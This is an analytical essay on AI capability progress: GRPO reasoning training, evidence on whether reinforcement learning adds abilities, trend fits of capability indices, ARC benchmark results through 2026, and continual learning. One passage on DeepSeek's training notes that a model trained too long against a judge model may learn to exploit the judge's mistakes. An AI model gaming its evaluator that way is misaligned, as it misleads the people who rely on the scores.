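In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar ability, along with its training method. Both companies relied on reinforcement learning, which had made AlphaGo Zero strong but had contributed less to language models. Reasoning training is the most recent candidate for a key insight. It is also easier to study than most, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training.

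### How the training works

DeepSeek's simplest experiment produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on problems with known answers, without showing it any human solutions. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, each with its working and a final answer. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
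2. A simple program checks the final answers, or runs test cases if the task was to write code. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. An update to the network makes the above-average solutions more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

There is also a reward for keeping the working separate from the answer, which the example below leaves out.

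DeepSeek's name for this method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The size of the push that each solution gets is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

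The full formula also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and penalises the model for drifting far from a recent version of itself. Earlier methods needed a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how well a solution was going. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 solutions per problem, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. On AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, the model's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. A revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* gives 77.9% for single attempts.

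The model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed it to. Its score rose fairly steadily for most of training, then jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution.

OpenAI has published much less about its training, but its results were similar. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's earlier model:

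| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average of single attempts | 12% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o's AIME score is slightly lower in an appendix, at 9.3%. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy on AIME improved smoothly with more training and with more time to reason about each problem.

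### What the gain depended on

DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes close to the cleanest test of a single ingredient, since only the training changed and the network stayed the same. But part of such a gain can be trivial, because a freshly pretrained model continues text and may not put its answer where the checking program looks for it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training of small models mostly taught them the required format. When the experimenters continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy measured without regard to formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning.

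The method also needs a strong model to start from. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, and got worse results than when it trained that model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this material enabled the model to write plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

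Epoch AI lists an estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 operations for the extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1, about 18% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. This is a real case of the overhang in the argument's fourth premise. Companies had spent years building pretrained models, and a relatively small amount of extra training then made them much better at mathematics.

### Precursors

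The idea that language models do better when they write out their reasoning was more than two years old. Wei and colleagues, who also wrote the survey of emergent abilities, showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to produce this improvement. Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" also helped. Both methods are forms of chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no extra training.

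Other researchers had trained models to judge or improve reasoning. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that scores solutions to mathematics problems so that a program can sample many and keep the highest-scoring one. OpenAI similarly raised o1's AIME result to 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts at each problem. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. STaR already had most of the training loop that DeepSeek later used, though GRPO also trains on failed attempts.

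Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI prototype, called Q*, that could solve school mathematics problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024 and used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on harder competition problems.

The same algorithm added about five points in early 2024 and 55 points, on a different test, a year later. The main differences were that the starting model was far larger and could write longer solutions. The earlier systems were much less impressive, which gives the argument's third premise some support. But they did work, and each improved on what came before. Anyone following this research in 2022 could have predicted the approach, though probably not how well it would work.

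OpenAI's lead was also short. It hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, yet DeepSeek matched an early version of o1 on the AIME math exam within months. Chollet had seen competitors catch up just as quickly in Kaggle competitions.

### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using the ones it gained in pretraining. If the training only improves reliability, its gains will run out unless pretraining also improves.

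Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let a model attempt each problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass-at-k. It measures reliability when k is one, but comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when k is in the hundreds.

To see why the two can differ, take an invented test with two problems. The percentages for each problem are the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

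| | Problem A | Problem B | Test score, 1 attempt | Test score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the models they had started from caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved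 in 256 attempts.

To check whether lucky guesses explained such results in mathematics, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school word problems. The untrained model had solved 25 of these hardest problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning throughout. Guessing is also a poor explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

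Several later experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identifies 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved an average of 23.5% of them per attempt, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a network's weights change almost in a straight line during this training, and interprets this as strengthening habits the network already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training on arithmetic changed what a model tended to write but left its internal representation of errors largely unchanged.

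The best counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in a family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all the test puzzles. The stages matter because, under the GRPO formula, a model that fails every attempt gets no training signal.

Other results suggest that models can extend a skill more easily than they can acquire one. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of algebra problems in which each problem needed the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning taught the model to handle chains of three to five if its earlier training had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if that training had included only single problems. Yuan and colleagues had found that a model could learn to combine skills it already had, and *Select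 and Improve* does not fully explain why its result differs.

Ordinary reasoning training seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable, though it can add new ones if the problems get harder gradually. Nearly all of this research used small models and fairly short training, so it is weak evidence about what large companies have achieved since. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

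A training method that only draws out existing abilities, adding none in Yue's sense, could still have enormous practical effects by making a model more reliable. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. If training raises its success rate to four in five, people can build on its work.

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds on the statistical scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

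When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7. The older trend, which rose by 6.4 points a year before rounding, stood at 134.3:

(142.7 − 134.3) / 6.4 = 1.3 years

The uncertainty in o1's own score puts it about 1.0 to 1.5 years ahead of the older trend. The first version, o1-mini, had come out in September and was only 0.6 years ahead, with a score within the range expected from that trend. Both leads are far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

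Even 1.3 years may be too high, because the straight line averages over a speed-up among models without reasoning training. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. If 11 points a year was the normal rate by then, o1's lead over the best of these models equaled about eight months of progress.

METR measures progress by an AI's time horizon. An AI with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the figures that Epoch AI reproduces, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, had reached 30 minutes two months earlier. The margins of error are so wide that the difference could easily be chance.

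### A jump in level and a change in slope

A new method can cause a one-off jump in ability, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or both. Reasoning models seem to have done both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures and tests how well each predicts later results. Three of the measures were best described by two separate lines, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models.

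Epoch AI's two trend lines for its index make it possible to separate the effects. At the release of the first reasoning models, the newer line was 4.7 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The middle column below shows what would have happened if that jump had been the only change:

| Date | Old trend continued | Old trend plus the jump | Trend of reasoning models |
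|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 137.3 |
| September 2025 | 139.0 | 143.7 | 151.5 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 148.4 | 162.0 |

By June 2026, reasoning models were about 18 points above the old trend, and roughly three-quarters of that lead came from the steeper slope. The full lead equals almost three years of progress at the old rate, but it built up over 21 months.

The missing key insight argument depends on a large jump in capability, because only that would leave other people no time to respond. A faster rate of progress can eventually change the world just as much, but through a series of models that everyone can see and test. Bostrom's formula allows for both, since a fall in recalcitrance would make all later effort more productive. So far, the effect on the rate of progress has been much larger than the immediate jump in capability.

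### Other explanations for the faster trend

The timing does not fit well with the view that reasoning training caused the whole change. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a line with one bend to its index and found that progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year around 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the announcement. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits that view better.

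The method may partly explain the early date. A bent line has to be continuous, so if there was a jump, the fit will tend to place the bend too early. Epoch AI's two newer trend lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, although nobody had released a reasoning model by then. But the speed-up among models without reasoning training does not depend on this choice of method, and suggests that something else was also improving.

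Several changes could explain the apparent break. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, companies began to spend more on reinforcement learning, let models use more compute for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The available data can't separate the effects of these changes. Some companies may have used more reinforcement learning before they released any model that reasoned at length. Smoothly accelerating curves also fit the data well on each measure, so there may have been no sharp break.

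If spending is the main cause, the faster trend could be temporary. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, appears from a launch slide to have used equal amounts for both. A company can very quickly increase the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning while that share is small. Once that share reaches half, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

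Yue's results point to a different limit. If the training only draws out existing abilities, progress must slow as the trained model's single-attempt score approaches the starting model's score with hundreds of attempts. In 2025 that limit was still far away. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 percentage points below the starting model's score with 256 attempts.

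The record up to 2026 does not show a clear slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models. No model had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend stood at about 165, but a gap of under three months is too short to be strong evidence of a slowdown. METR's time horizons had risen to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, more than seven times o1's, though the margin of error runs from under two hours to over 20 hours. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, including time horizons.

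### How far the gain spread

Reasoning training improved many results, but very unevenly. OpenAI found that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Its lead in graduate-level science was 33 percentage points in physics but less than 8 in biology. In blind comparisons, people preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

The largest gains came on tasks where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it reported no great improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks. For writing and conversation, it had to use another model to judge the answers. It did this only in the last 400 steps of training, because a model trained against such a judge for longer may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and stop improving.

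Epoch AI's evidence of faster progress has the same bias. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no change. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions their training had probably not covered. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

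## The ARC tests, built to detect a missing ability

François Chollet, who made the observation about Kaggle competitions, thinks intelligence shows mainly in how well a system learns tasks nobody prepared it for. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles that he believed no existing machine learning method could approach, and suggested what kind of program might solve them. People who think AI lacks a key ingredient rarely make such a specific prediction.

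### Intelligence as efficient learning

A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so we can assume that they could learn many other things. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers or to enormous amounts of practice. As Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can "buy" skill in this way without making a system more intelligent. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula is:

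intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how much the final problems differ from the practice problems. The full formula also gives more weight to more valuable tasks.

Suppose two systems each begin with a fifth of the information needed to solve a task. One gets another fifth from practice and the other gets the remaining four-fifths. If they reach the same skill and the generalization difficulty is the same, the first scores 2.5 times as high (1/0.4), because it used only two-fifths of the information. These quantities depend on the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so Chollet designed puzzles to approximate the idea.

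The puzzles are coloured grids. The solver usually sees about three examples, then has to draw the correct output for a new grid, with every cell right. In one puzzle, each example shows the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and the solution continues the line until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The puzzles involve only ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC.

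Chollet suggested treating each puzzle as a search for a short program that turns the input into the output. Designers would first write a programming language with those basic ideas built in. The solver would use this language to generate many candidate programs, keep those that worked on the examples, and rank them by a criterion it could learn from earlier solutions.

He also thought that a program with human-level ability on ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

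### Three tests and their scores

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, an organisation that runs the tests and a yearly competition. ARC Prize (2024) described the competition as an experiment to find out whether general AI needs new ideas. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses more complex puzzles of the same kind.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. A player scores 100% by completing every level in no more actions than a typical successful human player takes.

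| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | Near 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of o3, with less and more compute | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3, at $2.52 a puzzle | 2.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
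| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch, standard setup | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard setup | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup, about $26,000 in total | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup, about $19,000 in total | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard and adapted setups | 70.3% and 100% |

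The setups differ in what a model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 81.2% in the standard setup, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### What raised the scores on the grid puzzles

Competition entries on ARC-AGI-1 had already improved from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, before o3, so the rise was more gradual than it looks in a direct comparison of GPT-3 and o3. Scores were similar on a separate ARC Prize leaderboard that allowed the largest language models and about a thousand times as much compute, so size and compute were evidently not enough by themselves.

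According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and the preview used close to the maximum available compute. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less compute and was not trained directly on the puzzles. It scored 53% on its medium setting. Models that wrote a single chain of reasoning usually scored no more than about 30%, so the released o3 was a real advance, although ARC Prize could only speculate about how it worked. The preview scored up to 35 points higher than the released o3, which could have been due to the compute, the training data or other differences between the models.

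The same model scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) credits much of that year's later progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to improve it. The startup Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by building such a loop around it, without changing the model. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

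Costs soon fell. Later that December, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. A high score can therefore hide the inefficiency that Chollet's definition is meant to penalise.

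Training on similar puzzles probably helped too. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, but could not tell how much this had helped or whether Google had done it on purpose.

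The competition limits entrants to modest hardware, and its winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents wrote and tested programs, and another revised their answers. The entry also depended on compressing a 176-billion-parameter language model to fit on four chips. Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

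This is good evidence for the many-parts view of these systems, but all the parts were built around a language model that could already write programs. A much smaller model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard. The pretrained model may have contributed more than any of Frieder's choices.

### Memory and the jump on ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose most steeply on ARC-AGI-3, which also provided the clearest test of one ingredient. In spring 2026, the best models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize found three systematic errors in 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI then looked at its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing mathematics problem but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games.

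OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also removed the oldest moves once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

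Memory was a missing part in this test, and turning on both settings greatly improved the score. But OpenAI already used these settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so its customers gained no new ability.

Other teams got even better results from existing models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, test its predictions against earlier moves, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, this method scored 99% on the public games. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, later reported that its own setup raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

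Better models also raised scores. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score two months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not single out one discovery.

More reasoning per move can't explain Astra's near-perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. On the adapted setup, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest level and no more than 99.9% at any other. Effort mattered much more on the standard setup, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Extra reasoning may partly make up for poor memory, since a model that loses its plan has to work it out again.

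### Did AI gain the ingredient Chollet described?

Chollet's proposal has held up well in some respects. Successful systems do search for programs, and use a trained model to decide which ones to try. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on the 2025 competition, describes refinement loops as repeated program optimization for each task. Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record the positions of objects and plan sequences of moves. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

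Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", but his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is. Separate evidence also supports combining the two. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either achieved alone.

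Chollet was less accurate about how AI would gain this ability. He thought hand-coding basic human knowledge into a programming language was critical to progress towards general AI. Language models instead learned to write programs by training on human text and code, then improved through reinforcement learning. They became good at ARC through extensions of the deep learning methods he had considered unable to approach it.

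Whether Chollet's proposal is confirmed also depends on what counts as program search. ARC Prize suggests that a chain of reasoning is a program written in ordinary language. By that definition, almost any successful reasoning model would confirm the proposal, which makes it hard to test. Bensinger's definition of general reasoning has the same problem. A narrower definition, in which the system writes explicit rules and checks them, fits Zeng and colleagues' method well and Astra's at least partly.

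If this was the missing ingredient, it had useful precursors. The leader of the ARC-AGI-3 competition in mid-2026 also used a small language model that wrote and ran Python, according to ARC Prize (2026). Several groups found similar methods within months, much as two teams had found AlphaGo Zero's training loop.

### Was it a discontinuity?

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what the best models can do. The size of the step depends almost entirely on the trend one assumes. On the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.51% to 7.78% in about four months, then to 62.7% in about two more. A straight line through the first two scores rises by 1.8 points a month:

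(62.7 − 7.78) / 1.8 − 2 ≈ 28 months ahead of trend

But the first two scores also fit exponential growth, with the score nearly doubling every month. At that rate, reaching 62.7% would take three months, so Astra was only about one month early. Two scores are too few to tell which trend is right, but both estimates of how early Astra was are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The way ARC Prize chooses its tests also makes a steep rise likely. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and when AI masters them it looks for new ones. Suppose AI acquires 100 abilities over ten years, each within a few months. The average score across all 100 would rise by about ten points a year, but someone who always tested an ability AI still lacked would see one sudden jump after another.

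Broader results fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol in many ways, but most of its abilities did not improve eightfold. The score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer for practical work, rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, notes that Astra also set a record on Epoch AI's index but made only a small gain on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

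One could reply that learning an unfamiliar game is more fundamental than the skills in those other tests. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games. The result is impressive evidence that Astra learns quickly within a game. But the score doesn't account for relevant knowledge from before the game, as Chollet's formula does. Astra was trained on far more text and code than any person has read, though human players may have played similar games before.

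The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success may not carry over to messier work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

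Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is still trying to create such tasks. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas.

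## Continual learning and brain-like learning: what is now said to be missing

Companies fix a language model's parameters before they release it. After GPT-6 Astra works out an unfamiliar game, its network is therefore the same as before, and anything it discovered survives only as text that someone saves and shows it again. Many of those who still expect a key insight think the missing idea is whatever lets people keep what they learn. This ability is usually called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, without losing earlier skills.

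### Why networks forget

A company could easily keep training a model while customers use it, but each update tends to damage what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a spam filter has two adjustable numbers, *a* for the word "free" and *b* for the word "prize". It scores a message by adding the numbers for whichever of these words appear in the message. Spam should score 1 and other mail 0.

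1. The filter trains on a spam message that contains both words. Both numbers start at zero and rise equally until each is 0.5, so the message scores 1.
2. It then trains only on an innocent message that contains "free". This lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* alone, because "prize" does not appear.
3. The spam message now scores 0.5, so the filter has half forgotten it.

If *a* were 0 and *b* were 1, the filter would classify both messages correctly, and training on the two together would find those values. Training on the second message alone did not favor those values. In a language model, billions of parameters each contribute to many skills, so a change that helps with one customer's accounts can make the model worse at French.

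Developers can prevent most forgetting by mixing old training examples in with the new ones. This works when a company trains a new model, but it is slow and expensive to do every time a user teaches the model something. In a reader discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one participant pointed out that each business would also need its own copy of the model, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. Since developers already train new models every couple of months, they may have had little commercial reason to solve the problem.

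### What notes and long contexts supply

Current models make up for some of this with text. A model's context, everything it can read while it works, can include instructions, documents and a record of what it has done so far. GPT-3 could pick up tasks from examples in its context. On ARC-AGI-3, one model's score nearly tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised its history. If a job is too long for the context, the model can write notes to read later.

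Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as which manager approves large expenses, but less well for skills. A beginner who read a pianist's notes of every correction from a year of lessons would still play like a beginner. One participant in an online discussion described language models as always on their "first day on the job", however many notes they had from earlier work. But using notes is a skill that reinforcement learning can improve, and one of Byrnes's readers expects such training to be enough for models to learn on the job.

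Most of the visible progress in 2026 was of this kind and came in small steps. Software kept more of a model's reasoning, summarised long histories better and gave models better places to store notes. These changes made models more useful without letting a released model improve its own parameters.

### Continual backpropagation

Sutton has also worked on a related problem: a network can lose its ability to learn anything new. He, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published tests of this in *Nature* in 2024. In one test, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then did the same with thousands of other pairs, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, so the drop showed that the network had become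 worse at learning.

One reason is that some units, the small calculating elements in a network, stop contributing. Continual backpropagation finds these units and resets them. It estimates each unit's usefulness from a running average of

activity of the unit × total size of its outgoing connections

A unit with an activity of 0.5 and outgoing connections that total 2 scores 1. A unit with an activity of 0.1 and outgoing connections that total 0.3 scores 0.03, and is a good candidate for replacement. The method gives the new unit random incoming connections and sets its outgoing ones to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. It also protects new units from replacement for a while, because they need time to become useful. The network continued to learn new pairs well with this method.

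In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The photograph test is weak support for that, because it measured how well the network learned the newest pair rather than how well it retained the old ones. Resetting units could make forgetting worse, since a recently inactive unit may hold a skill the network rarely uses. The results show that a small change to ordinary training can fix a serious weakness in continual learning, and that partial progress is possible and measurable.

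### What Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun think is missing

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student. Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) that Sutton thinks current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". In the October interview he estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This figure is his judgement and does not indicate how suddenly the rest might arrive. As with the mind of twenty parts, that depends on whether the missing parts would add to a model's abilities or whether their absence is holding all of those abilities back.

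Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis: no agent can hold, and no simulator can reproduce, more than a small part of the world's complexity. They argue that whatever an agent learns is therefore only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting. So they want agents that learn from their own experience, and they consider training on artificial data a big mistake.

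Their design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps, such as walking to the door. The agent learns to predict where each option will lead, then plans with options instead of single movements, as 钟 explained in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (2026). This can greatly shorten planning. A journey of 60 steps with three choices at each step has 3^60 possible plans, or about 4 × 10^28. If each option lasts 20 steps and the agent always has three to choose from, there are only 27.

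Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continually on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If it succeeded, the overhang would be very large. The electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre could power five million such agents, though they might need different chips. But Sutton calls for several new ideas, and Oak Lab's research programme has many parts, so his view only partly fits the key insight argument.

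Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks AI has now returned to "the age of research". In a November 2025 interview, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he regards as the fundamental problem. He wants to build something like a very bright teenager, who knows little about most jobs but can learn any of them after starting work. He said he had ideas about how to achieve this but would not discuss them in public. According to a rumour repeated on a podcast, his company is working on test-time training, which updates a model's parameters while someone is using it.

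Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the main thing missing is a world model, which predicts what will happen in an environment and how actions would change it. One of his arguments against language models concerns accumulating mistakes. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then:

chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)^n

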